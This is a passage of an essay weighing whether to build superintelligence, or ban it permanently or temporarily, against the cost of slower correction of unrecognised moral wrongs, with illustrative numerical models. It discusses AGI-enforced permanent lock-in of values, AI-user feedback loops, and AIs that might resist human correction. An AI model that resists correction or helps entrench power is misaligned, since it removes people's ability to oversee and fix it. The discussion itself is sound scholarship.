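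There is some evidence that other skills can fade when people rely on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they examined without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the fall. Spotting growths is also very different from judging right and wrong, which people do every day with their families and colleagues. But someone whose moral judgement had faded might never find out, whereas a doctor who misses a growth may learn of it when the patient falls ill.

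Uncritical deference to AI would be a particular problem for Aguirre's proposal, which relies on people to control their tools. Human control achieves little if the people in charge approve whatever the AI recommends, and the experiments by Landes and colleagues suggest that many would. The design of the tools therefore matters a lot, because a Socratic assistant would make people practise moral reasoning, while one that only gave verdicts would let them stop reasoning for themselves.

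### Smarter people instead of smarter machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they propose instead using biotechnology to make some people much more intelligent, in the hope that these people could work out how to build AI safely. Such people might also be unusually good at moral philosophy. Unlike an AI, they would certainly know what pain feels like, and they would probably start with ordinary human concerns.

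Existing methods of raising human intelligence are weak and slow. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that choosing the embryo with the best genetic score out of ten would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. The child would then need at least two decades to become a philosopher. Editing many genes at once might achieve much more, but nobody knows how to do that safely, and a mistake could harm a child who never agreed to the experiment. Aguirre himself cites the limits on bioengineering humans as a precedent for limiting AI.

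Enhanced people would also have their own interests. If Anderson is right that unaccountable power distorts moral judgement, a small elite much cleverer than everyone else might be exceptionally good at justifying whatever suited them.

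## Could building superintelligence, or banning it for good, make errors harder to correct?

Williams proposes faster moral discovery as one remedy for an unrecognised catastrophe, and a society that can change course quickly once it has found its error as another. Williams thinks countries should save for moral emergencies as they stockpile supplies for military ones, because ending a wrong usually costs money. People have to close old institutions, open new ones and perhaps compensate the victims, and a country deep in debt may be unable to afford it. The design of towns can also make errors harder to correct. Many American towns are so spread out that people can only get around by car. If there turned out to be a strong moral reason to give up private cars, people would have to rebuild those towns almost completely.

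Laws can be just as hard to change. Williams recommends sunset clauses, which end a law after a fixed time unless people who have lived under it choose to keep it. The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which banned alcohol from 1920, did the opposite. Congress could have asked only for the power to regulate alcohol, but it wrote the ban itself into the Constitution. Later majorities who had seen the results therefore needed a supermajority to undo it, which they got in 1933.

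### An amendment to protect slavery for ever

By February 1861 seven southern states had left the Union because they feared that the federal government would abolish slavery. Congress tried to reassure the South with the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied Congress the power to abolish slavery in any state and forbidden any later amendment granting that power. Both houses passed it by the required two-thirds majority. Abraham Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making the protection "express and irrevocable". A few states ratified the amendment, but the Civil War soon made it pointless, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

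Williams understands why Congress did this, since the amendment might have prevented the war. But he thinks that didn't justify it, even from the point of view of people who approved of slavery, because they should have allowed for the chance that they were wrong. That is a lot to ask of anyone facing a war that would kill more than 600,000 soldiers, but the amendment would have left about four million people and their descendants in slavery, with no legal way for the rest of the country to free them.

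The amendment might not have lasted. A later Congress could have tried to repeal it first and abolish slavery afterwards, and lawyers would have argued about whether that was allowed. More importantly, judges, soldiers and voters would have had to keep enforcing it, and each new generation could have refused.

### Rules that enforce themselves

Superintelligence would probably help a society meet the first part of Williams's test. It could make countries rich enough to pay for almost any reform and could plan the transition. But it could also create a danger of lock-in, where values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time.

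In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a dominant country or alliance could use AGI to make a constitution permanent. The country or alliance would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then give the AGI control of the police and the army, or make their robots obey it. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that nobody could destroy them all. If the working AGIs drifted as they learned, it could reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court had to interpret the US Constitution. Under such a system, the Corwin Amendment, once ratified, could have stayed in force without anyone's continued support.

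Other causes of moral change could also disappear. An AGI trained to imitate Stalin would not die as human leaders do, and copies of it could fill every post in the government and army. Children disagree with their parents, but people may be able to choose the values of the digital minds they create, and perhaps one day those of their children. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science advances when an older generation dies and one with better ideas grows up. If morality advances in the same way, a society that designs its successors to agree with it could stop improving, even without a dictator. People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot could choose to be incapable of doubt, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to make their disgust at some unpopular view permanent.

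A government could achieve permanent control in stages. If it could secure its power for ten years, it might use that time to develop the means of securing the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, mostly in ways other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

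That figure is a judgement, and the path to a permanent constitution has several steps that could fail. Somebody has to gain enough power, make an AGI reliably loyal to a text, and want their present values to last. The last step is plausible because rulers have often tried to stamp out rival beliefs. Robin Hanson doubts that the result would last forever. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in about a billion years. This is a fair objection to the word "forever", but people would still suffer if a wrong lasted a thousand years.

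Lock-in need not preserve terrible values, because the dominant power could instruct the AGI to protect elections and free debate so that people could keep changing their minds. But that power would have to see the value of this while believing it was right and having the means to make its opponents harmless. MacAskill notes that such a power might even think it reckless to leave the future open, because fascists might take over later.

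### Advisers that repeat what they hear

Errors could also become entrenched without anybody intending it, if people rely on AI advisers trained on present opinion. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a language model trained only on text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model's output treats a second world war as unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. Its training data also can't include Bentham's defence of homosexuality, because the first fragment did not appear until 1931.

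Today's models are similarly limited to what people have written so far, and companies then train them further on what people now approve of. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, warn that AI trained in this way may reinforce our moral blind spots by repeating them to millions of users. They propose training AI on how values change over time. To test the idea, they collected texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, trained models to stand in for the people of each century, and set AI three tasks: keeping up with changing values, predicting later ones, and interacting with the simulated people without holding back their moral progress.

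The simplest method of projecting past trends forward did worse than either following current values or using a more elaborate projection. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. Their simulated people reflected the values of their centuries only to a limited extent, and nearly all the texts were in English. A more serious problem is that the tests count any movement towards later values as progress. This is a reasonable shortcut if Huemer is right about the last few centuries, but if values only drift, or have been getting worse, an AI trained this way would just adopt the next mistaken values sooner.

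AI models' moral judgments differ from the public's, however. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared how models and a representative sample of Americans judged 116 short moral scenarios. Most models gave more weight to care and fairness, relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity, than the Americans did. Each company's larger models differed from the public more than its smaller ones did. This weakens the claim that AI will preserve average opinion, but it is no evidence that the models are correcting it. They could be reinforcing the opinions of a narrower group, such as the people who write most online or the staff who train the models.

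Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* that an AI's moral outlook can influence its users' moral judgements. They built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one or the other. Their judgements moved towards the chatbot's approach, and much of the change remained two weeks later.

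In a second experiment, 274 Americans also considered 11 policies that their local government might introduce, including mandatory vaccination, gun restrictions, legal euthanasia and the death penalty. The rule-based chatbot had never discussed any of them. But the more it strengthened people's attachment to rules, the less willing they were to vote for each of the 11, liberal or conservative. Lyu and colleagues think this is because people who focus on not breaking moral rules see supporting a new policy as riskier than leaving things alone. If so, a popular adviser could make a whole society slower to reform. But many of the policies involved force or killing, so people might have disliked them even if they had been in place for years. The chatbot that reasoned from consequences had no consistent effect on support for the policies.

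These influences could build on each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which an AI learns what its users believe, tells them a combined version, and then learns from them again. Users treat the AI as an independent source, although it is partly repeating their own opinions, so everyone counts the same evidence more than once. In the paper's mathematical model, an AI with *n* users gives each user's belief a weight *a* compared with its own, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight *b*. If *n* × *a* × *b* is greater than 1, the group becomes ever more confident and never settles on the truth. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1. The users keep making new observations, but these add to their knowledge at a steady rate, while the loop multiplies their confidence in what they already believed.

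Real people also talk to each other and check facts, and an AI with a billion users would give each user very little weight. The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues examined a year of ChatGPT use by about 167,000 people and found that the moral, political and religious ideas in their messages tended to become less varied after OpenAI switched to an updated model. Over the whole period, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to the weaker GPT-3.5. Falling variety is not always bad, since opinions about slavery also became less varied as abolitionists won the argument.

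None of these loops requires superintelligence. A society that banned it but gave everyone an AI adviser would face the same problem, perhaps for longer, because its advisers would be less able to discover things independently of their users. A superintelligence could tell people they were wrong, but whether it did would depend on its training. MacAskill expects companies to prefer models that make predictable moral judgements, keep to the status quo and avoid controversy. He would rather have AIs that care about finding out what is good, because an AI with slightly faulty moral reasoning might correct itself, while one with slightly faulty values would want to keep them. But the AIs he prefers might also resist people who tried to correct them, so making AI open to moral discovery conflicts with keeping it under human control.

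### Minds that people could own

Superintelligence could also create a new moral catastrophe, the mistreatment of digital minds. Nobody has shown that any present AI can suffer, but MacAskill expects that almost all minds will eventually be digital, because digital minds can copy themselves quickly, need less energy than people and can live where people can't. If digital minds have interests, how people treat them could matter more than anything else people do.

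Owners might make such minds work without rest and delete them when the work is done. If ending a mind is bad in itself, this could mean far more deaths than any war has caused. The minds might not suffer, and might even enjoy their work, but some philosophers think it is wrong to own a being with moral status, however contented it is. Others would see no victim. The disagreement would be hard to settle because the owners would have designed the contentment.

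Giving every digital mind a vote is also dangerous, because whoever could make the most copies could win an election. People would lose control of their own institutions, perhaps to minds with no interests at all. There are many intermediate options, such as protecting digital minds from cruelty without giving them a vote, or letting them own property and sue in court, as companies do. Each of these might still be gravely wrong. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill, a moral philosopher, said he had "no clue" what a society would look like in which people and digital minds live together well.

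An error about the rights of digital minds could be unusually hard to correct. Enslaved people ran away, broke tools and testified, all of which was evidence against the claim that they were happy. MacAskill expects companies to train AIs not to ask for rights, because the companies will want to keep what the AIs earn. People would then lack the best evidence of the wrong, and could infer nothing from the AIs' silence. Giving digital minds the vote could be equally hard to reverse, because they would be the majority and would have to agree to give it up.

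Not building superintelligence would reduce this danger but not remove it. Chickens can suffer without being very intelligent, and the same might be true of simple AI tools, so a society that ran billions of these tools could still be mistreating them.

### Would a permanent ban be any better?

A permanent ban on superintelligence would let people today decide for later generations, who would know more. Those generations might learn how to build superintelligence safely, or discover that they are committing a terrible wrong they can't end without it.

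Enforcing the ban could create its own danger. Hanson notes that MacAskill's protection against one kind of lock-in, in which the most aggressive cultures crowd out the rest, calls for a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would also need a strong authority to find and inspect large computing centres, and that authority might start to use its powers for other purposes. But international inspectors have checked nuclear sites for decades without becoming a world government, so a ban that covered only the largest computers need not lead to tyranny.

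A ban has one great advantage over building superintelligence: people can repeal it. If a superintelligence escaped human control or helped a few people seize power, the damage might be permanent. This makes a ban the safer choice for anyone who is very unsure which is right. But repealing a ban would not help victims who had died while it was in force, and politicians might leave it in place for centuries.

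A ban with a review date would keep more options open. MacAskill recommends "explicitly temporary commitments" for major new laws and institutions after AGI, so that each would end after, say, 20 years unless people renewed it. He applies this to the rights of AIs, the ownership of space and the control of any national or international AGI project, rather than to a ban on superintelligence, but the same reasoning applies, because we should not settle for ever what we don't yet understand. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because the Earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, put a similar idea into practice by starting under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent ones started after five years and took another four. Countries other than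 the United States found it easier to join because they knew the first terms were temporary.

Review dates have drawbacks. MacAskill warns that countries and companies could spend huge sums competing for influence when a review came due. They might also use the time beforehand to prepare, as Danish slaveholders did before their country's ban on the slave trade took effect. An AI company that knew when a ban would end could, for example, stockpile chips.

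Under an ordinary sunset clause, a law lapses if nobody can agree to renew it. That suits a ban on alcohol, because a country that regrets the lapse can pass another ban, but it is much less suitable for a ban on superintelligence, where a deadlocked vote could allow something that nobody can undo. It would be safer to require a public review every ten or twenty years, with the ban continuing until a majority chose to lift it. Requiring a supermajority would let a minority keep the ban in place long after most people had learned that it was a mistake.

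### Is it dangerous to make change easy?

All of this assumes that a society should want to be able to change. In *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?*, Danaher argues that Williams isn't justified in assuming this, because if we are so uncertain about morality, his own remedies are risky too.

Faster inquiry through an open market in moral ideas could spread errors sooner if people are biased towards them. Censorship might slow the spread of bad ideas, but it also blocks reforms that a society needs. Danaher thinks striking exactly the right balance may be impossible if our uncertainty is really so wide. Making change easier has the same problem. People wrote values into rigid constitutions partly to protect themselves from revolutionaries who would ruin the country in the name of a new moral insight. Danaher concludes that uncertainty on this scale is paralysing.

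Williams partly concedes the point, admitting that the measures he would consider to end an unknown catastrophe might themselves need reversing later. He compares the effort to a war, and is willing to consider a poorer way of life, less privacy, schools that concentrate on the most talented, and a medical system that does less to prolong the lives of the old. The worry about reversal is not remote, since Appiah already expects later generations to condemn how we treat the elderly.

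But Danaher's argument doesn't show that all choices are equally risky. Someone who doesn't know which choice is right still has reason to prefer one they can reverse. The revolutions Danaher has in mind did so much damage partly because the new rulers silenced their critics and cancelled elections, which made their errors hard to correct. Staying flexible therefore requires some rules that those in power can't change, above all the ones that let people criticise and replace them. This answers much of Danaher's worry about constitutions, but less of the worry about inquiry, because a free society can still debate openly and choose something dreadful, and the victims may die before it reverses that choice.

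Danaher considers another reply on Williams's behalf, that some moral knowledge is certain enough to guide action. Danaher's example is a form of negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. He finds it plausible and easier to apply, since we know more about what causes suffering than about what causes joy. But he thinks a society guided by such certainties would reform itself much more cautiously than Williams hopes.

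A society that took the reduction of suffering as its firmest principle would have to close most chicken farms at once, which would be one of the largest reforms in history. But it would be alarming to fix that principle permanently. Negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, implies in its strictest form that it would be best to end all life painlessly, because nobody could then suffer.

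Narrower moral certainties are safer to make permanent. The beliefs that nobody may own or torture another person have survived a long public fight, whereas in 1861 the country was still fighting over slaveholders' claim to their slaves. It therefore made sense to make slavery hard to restore in 1865, but not to make it impossible to abolish four years earlier. Yet even the Thirteenth Amendment contains an error of its time, an exception that allows forced labour as a punishment for crime. Southern states soon used this exception to arrest freed people on trivial charges and hire them out to plantations and mines. An AGI that enforced the amendment exactly as written would have protected the exception as well as the ban. Because people kept the power to change their laws, several states have removed similar exceptions from their own constitutions since 2018.

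## How much would forgoing superintelligence add to the cost?

Williams thinks people should be willing to make sacrifices on the scale of a war to speed up moral discovery. Hedging against each suspected wrong separately would require smaller sacrifices, but precautions conflict with each other, and nobody can guard against a wrong they haven't thought of.

So he recommends getting better at finding and correcting errors in general, a precaution that would help whichever wrong is real. He argues that the wars to end slavery and stop the Holocaust were worth fighting, so ending an unrecognised wrong of similar size is worth a comparable sacrifice. He admits that he wouldn't accept poorer lives or less privacy for the known benefits of progress alone, but he would once the unknown benefits are included. Southerners before the Civil War were right that abolition would damage their economy,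 but wrong to think that this outweighed the harm of slavery.

This argument assumes that a catastrophe is under way. Anyone who puts the chance at 50 per cent should presumably be willing to give up about half as much.

Being willing to make sacrifices for faster moral discovery does not justify gambling on superintelligence, even though it might find errors faster than anything else. A government that raises taxes to pay for research knows roughly what people are giving up, and can lower taxes again if the research fails. If superintelligence goes wrong, people may lose the power to correct their errors, which the sacrifice was meant to secure. Williams warns that technical knowledge without moral wisdom can be very harmful, and asks what would have happened if Genghis Khan had known how to build nuclear missiles.

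### What is moral information worth?

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) offers a way to estimate the value of moral discovery, using the method that decision theorists apply to ordinary facts. The value of a piece of information is the difference between how well someone can expect to choose with it and how well they can expect to choose without it. Apart from any peace of mind it brings, the information is therefore valuable only if it might change what they do.

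In the book's main example, the leader of a foundation has $10 million to give away. The Against Malaria Foundation would provide a year of healthy life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. Cage-free campaigns would move 3,800 hens out of cages for every $100. The leader is 99 per cent sure that this has no value, but sees a 1 per cent chance that improving a hen's year in this way is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If so, the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million healthy human years. Multiplied by the 1 per cent chance, that comes to 38,000, so the money should go to the Against Malaria Foundation.

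If the leader could find out the truth about hens before deciding, there would be a 1 per cent chance that the answer would make the leader switch and gain 3.7 million years. Otherwise it would change nothing, so the answer is worth 37,000 years on average. At $100 a year, the leader should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for it. If the total budget is fixed, that works out at 27 per cent.

No amount of spending can make the leader certain about a moral question. If the leader thinks that the weight of philosophical argument favours the right answer 90 per cent of the time, finding out which answer it favours is worth 18.5 per cent of the budget. At 75 per cent reliability it is worth 2.9 per cent, and at 70 per cent it is worth nothing, because the leader would spend the money on malaria even if the arguments favoured spending it on the hens.

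People can spend time as well as money on moral information. In another of the book's examples, a student is choosing between a legal career that would help her family and charity work that would save strangers' lives. On the book's figures, she could reasonably spend 16 of her 40 working years studying ethics if that would tell her for certain how much more her family should count than strangers. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord invented the probabilities in both examples. They conclude that moral research is one of the most important priorities of our time, and estimate that the world probably spends less than 0.05 per cent of its income on it.

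Advice is worth nothing if the adviser's reliability is below a certain threshold. Most people think an unrecognised wrong is probably not wrong at all, so only a very reliable adviser could justify doing anything expensive about it. In the hen example, the leader should ignore any adviser who is right less than about 73 per cent of the time. A superintelligence might be much more reliable than that, but its advice would be useful only if people had good reason to think so.

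*Moral Uncertainty* also distinguishes the value of information from the downsides of getting it. If the student could learn most of what she needs in three years, she should stop after three. Similarly, the case for superintelligence rests only on what it would add to what people could discover with AI tools, and its dangers count against it.

### An illustrative model

A simple model with invented figures illustrates how much forgoing superintelligence might add to the cost. In this model, the cost of an error is the wrong done each year multiplied by the number of years until people correct it. Recognizing the error takes 60 years without AI, 20 with AI tools and 2 with superintelligence. Uptake and correction together take another 30 years in each case.

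| | Recognition | Uptake and correction | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| With AI tools | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| With superintelligence | 2 | 30 | 32 |

Superintelligence would end the wrong 58 years sooner than people without AI would, and tools would end it 40 years sooner. Using tools but forgoing superintelligence would therefore prolong the wrong by 18 years. For a wrong with a million victims a year, the size Williams looks for, that means 18 million more victims.

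The 18-year gap comes entirely from slower recognition. If uptake and correction took 100 years instead of 30, every total would rise by 70 years and the gap would still be 18, though it would be a smaller share of each total.

The gap would be wider if superintelligence also sped up the later stages, perhaps by inventing a meat substitute that nearly everyone preferred to meat. If it cut those stages to 5 years, it would end the wrong in 7 years, and forgoing it would add 43. Tools might also shorten the later stages, which would narrow the gap again.

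Some wrongs are also growing. If the number of land animals killed for food kept rising at its 2024 rate, people would be killing two and a half times as many each year after 50 years, and they would kill as many in the 18 extra years as they would in 38 years at today's level. The same delay would do less harm if a practice were already dying out.

### What if superintelligence entrenches the error?

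So far, the model covers only the case where superintelligence works as people hope. If it has a 10 per cent chance of entrenching the error for 1,000 years, perhaps by letting a government enforce its present values, the expected total is 0.9 × 32 + 0.1 × 1,000, or about 129 years. That is much worse than relying on tools, and worse even than having no AI.

The wrong lasts equally long on average with superintelligence and with tools when the chance of entrenchment is about 2 per cent. If all goes well, superintelligence ends the wrong 18 years sooner than tools. If it entrenches the error, the wrong lasts 968 years longer than if all had gone well, and 18 is about 2 per cent of 968. If superintelligence could complete the later stages in 5 years, it would be worth building at any risk below about 4 per cent. But if entrenchment lasted 10,000 years, a risk of only 0.2 per cent would cancel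 the benefit in the original case.

The severity of the wrong does not affect this comparison, because it multiplies both sides equally. The 2 per cent is the risk that superintelligence would have to add to the risk that exists without it. People could entrench an error with weaker AI or no AI, and a superintelligence might prevent them from doing so.

Nobody can estimate such chances to within a few percentage points. Someone who puts the extra risk at 1 per cent should favour superintelligence in the original case, and someone who puts it at 5 per cent should favour tools, but neither could easily show the other was wrong.

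### What if some errors are beyond tools?

Tools do well in the model partly because they eventually find every error. If they never find one error in ten, and a ban on superintelligence lasts 1,000 years, nine in ten errors end after 50 years and the rest last as long as the ban, for an average of 145 years. Superintelligence would then be the better choice unless its chance of entrenching errors was above about 12 per cent.

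| Assumptions | Years with tools only | Years with superintelligence, if all goes well | Chance of 1,000-year entrenchment at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 50 | 32 | 2% |
| Superintelligence cuts the later stages to 5 years | 50 | 7 | 4% |
| Tools miss a tenth of errors during a 1,000-year ban | 145 | 32 | 12% |
| Both changes | 145 | 7 | 14% |

The error that tools miss accounts for 100 of the 145 years. So under a long ban, the strongest reason to want superintelligence is that it might find errors people would never find without it. How quickly it finds the other errors matters much less. Nobody knows whether such undiscoverable errors exist, since a wrong that nobody ever recognised could not appear in the historical record.

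People might also know about a moral error but be unable to fix it, even with tools short of superintelligence. Trawler crews, for example, still have no practical way to kill thousands of fish painlessly. If inventing one required a superintelligence, the fish would go on suffering for as long as the ban lasted.

### A temporary halt or a permanent ban

A temporary halt would avoid most of the cost of a very long ban. Suppose that people wait 50 years before building superintelligence, which then takes its usual 32 years to end whatever tools have missed. Nine errors in ten end after 50 years and the other after 82, so the average is about 53. With a halt of 100 years, the average is 58. (Counted in the same way, the 1,000-year ban averages 148 years.)

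Most of the cost therefore comes early in the halt. For roughly the first 20 years, while people are still using tools to look for the errors, each year of the halt delays the end of nearly every wrong by a year. After that, each additional year prolongs only the errors that tools can't find, and adds about a tenth of a year to the average delay.

Waiting also leaves fewer errors to entrench. Even if nobody learned anything about making AI safe in 50 years, and the chance of entrenchment were still 10 per cent, the average would be about 63 years, less than half of the 129 years for building superintelligence immediately. This assumes that the superintelligence wouldn't bring back wrongs that people had already ended, which may be too optimistic.

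The harm a permanent ban would add depends almost entirely on the moral errors that tools would miss. If tools would miss none, each error, including any that arises later, lasts 18 years longer than it would with a superintelligence that worked well. If tools would miss some, the victims of those errors go on suffering until people lift the ban or abandon the practice for some other reason.

A halt meant to be temporary may not stay temporary. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the problem to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time the planned end date arrived, people could decide to wait a little longer, perhaps for good reasons. The people in charge are usually neither very old nor very sick, so they can expect to live long enough to wait for more safety research. By the time they are old or sick themselves, younger people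 with the same reason to wait may have replaced them. The victims of an unrecognised wrong would have even less say over the date than the old and the sick.

Bostrom expects that competition would usually prevent endless postponement. For example, if the leading company uses its head start to do extra safety work, its pause ends when a rival catches up. He thinks the risk of endless postponement is greater under an international ban, because strict enforcement would leave no country where the work could continue. If a 50-year halt had a one in five chance of lasting 1,000 years, the average in the model would rise from 53 to 72. The halt would still be better than accepting a 10 per cent chance of entrenchment now, but worse than accepting a 1 per cent chance.

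### Speed, safety and people now alive

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considered a much larger loss from delay. If an advanced civilisation could fill many galaxies with happy people, each year of delay in getting there would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of that time, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of permanent ruin by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

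In 2026, Bostrom instead asked what would be best for the people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it lengthens the average life as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

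The threshold is so high because 1,400 years is much longer than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then allows for safety research, which can make waiting worthwhile. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, his basic formula implies that people should launch superintelligence as soon as the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, that would take roughly nine years. Another year of research would then lower the risk by just under two percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and four in five of them would have survived an earlier launch.

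More elaborate versions of Bostrom's model account for quality of life, people's aversion to risk and the chance to test systems before using them. Many of them favour developing the technology quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the system to study.

These calculations leave out future generations and any digital minds that might have moral status. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that a planned analysis covering future generations might never get done.

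Counting only those already alive is a serious problem when the cost of delay is the harm done by an unrecognised wrong. Most farmed chickens die within two months of hatching, so almost all the chickens that would suffer because of a long delay do not exist yet. Including them makes delay look worse. However, death is the worst possible outcome in Bostrom's models, whereas a superintelligence that kept chickens in cages for another thousand years would be worse for them than one that killed everyone.

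Bostrom also argues that giving priority to the worst off favours launching superintelligence earlier, because people who are old, sick or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. The victims of a moral catastrophe are surely among the worst off. They would gain a great deal if superintelligence ended the catastrophe but would suffer most if it made the catastrophe permanent, so giving them priority doesn't clearly favour an earlier launch.

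His figures do help gauge the harm of slower moral discovery. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so the 18 million extra victims in the original model equal about fifteen weeks of deaths. If superintelligence could prevent most deaths, slower moral discovery might be a fairly small part of what people would lose by forgoing it, unless the hidden wrong is much larger than Williams's minimum. The wrong could easily be that large if the suffering of billions of farmed animals counts for much.

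### Who would agree to the gamble?

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 2026 paper's support for speed abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper considers only the well-being of people now alive, though many of them also care about future generations. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000. He also suspects that the paper's stated limits will let Bostrom disown a conclusion that politicians might act on.

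This last charge seems a little unfair. Bostrom says in the title that the paper is about existing people, and he writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Häggström's complaint that the paper never mentions consent is more persuasive. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula could also stand for the share of people who die. Read that way, the formula favours a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity, provided the rest live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to such a launch, even though it would lengthen the average life.

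A worldwide vote would protect voters better than it would protect the victims of an unrecognised wrong. Most voters would not see the wrong, and many of the victims might be animals, which cannot vote. A majority could reject superintelligence and leave the victims waiting longer for the wrong to be recognised, or approve it without considering what it might do to them.

### Is it now or never?

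Many people who oppose building superintelligence soon don't want to forgo it forever. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that he and Nate Soares would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They reject the choice between building it now and never building it. They accept that delay would normally lead to deaths, but they expect a superintelligence built hastily to kill the same people. In the meantime, they would use narrow AI to speed up medical research, and they recommend preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that future doctors can revive them.

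If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that building superintelligence now would almost certainly kill everyone, delay does very little harm compared with the alternative. If the danger is smaller, the harm from delay matters more, and their remedies would do little for most victims of an ongoing moral catastrophe. Brain preservation might save some people who would otherwise die too early, but it won't be used for billions of chickens.

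Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that waiting until people can build superintelligence safely has an "enormous asymmetric benefit", because almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards, whereas rushing could lose everything. This resembles Bostrom's 2003 argument. Aguirre's argument is strong for benefits that people can enjoy later, such as settling other planets. It is weaker for cures and for ending a moral catastrophe, because neither helps people who die before it comes. Waiting may still be right, but many people would miss out even if almost everyone benefited.

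Some longtermists, who give great weight to the very distant future, think that never building advanced AI would itself be a grave loss. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists permanent stagnation alongside extinction as a kind of existential catastrophe. These longtermists argue that without advanced AI, humanity probably couldn't settle the galaxy or protect itself from every natural disaster. It might live on Earth for another 100,000 years, until an asteroid or a supervolcano ended it, and achieve perhaps a billionth of what had been possible. On this view, nearly as much value would be lost as if humanity died out this century.

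This would happen only if AI tools were inadequate for settling the galaxy and every generation for 100,000 years kept the ban. Both are possible, but the second is hard to believe without some form of lock-in.

The argument is also a much weaker objection to long halts than it may appear. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a 1,000-year halt would take up a millionth of that time. For the victims of a wrong that people can't end without superintelligence, the same halt would mean a thousand years of harm. So someone who thinks of moral catastrophe as lost value could accept a very long halt, but someone who thinks of it as Williams does should want the halt to end as soon as it is safe.

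### What the model leaves out

Measuring only how long a wrong lasts gives an absurd result for extinction. If superintelligence killed everyone in its second year, every human wrong would end within two years, sooner than in any other case in the model. Extinction therefore has to count as a separate loss.

Extinction would cause eight billion deaths, as many as a wrong with a million victims a year would cause in 8,000 years. If we count only those deaths and ignore the fact that extinction might also end the wrong, a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction would cancel out the benefit of superintelligence ending the wrong 18 years sooner. Here, unlike with entrenchment, the size of the wrong matters. For a wrong as bad as one with 100 million human victims a year, the chance of extinction would have to be about 22 per cent. Counting the people who would otherwise have lived in the future would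 make the acceptable risk much smaller, at least for those who think that failing to create good lives is a loss. Some utilitarians would reply that AIs might live good lives in our place.

The model also leaves out any new wrong that superintelligence might create. If people built billions of digital minds and mistreated them, ending an older wrong 18 years early might not make up for it.

Multiplying victims by years assumes that wrongs can be summed across victims and years. Someone who rejects this could agree that a wrong that lasts 50 years is worse than one that lasts 32, but not that it is about 56 per cent worse. They might also deny that any number of shrimp in pain could matter as much as one murder. The break-even figures mean little to them, although they could still prefer to end a wrong sooner and to avoid making it permanent.

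People who believe in strong moral rights may object to the whole calculation on the grounds that nobody may expose others to a risk of death or permanent subjection without their consent, even to rescue a larger number. This is a powerful objection to building superintelligence, but it doesn't show that waiting is innocent. A society that is committing a moral catastrophe is violating its victims' rights for as long as the practice lasts, not merely failing to rescue them.

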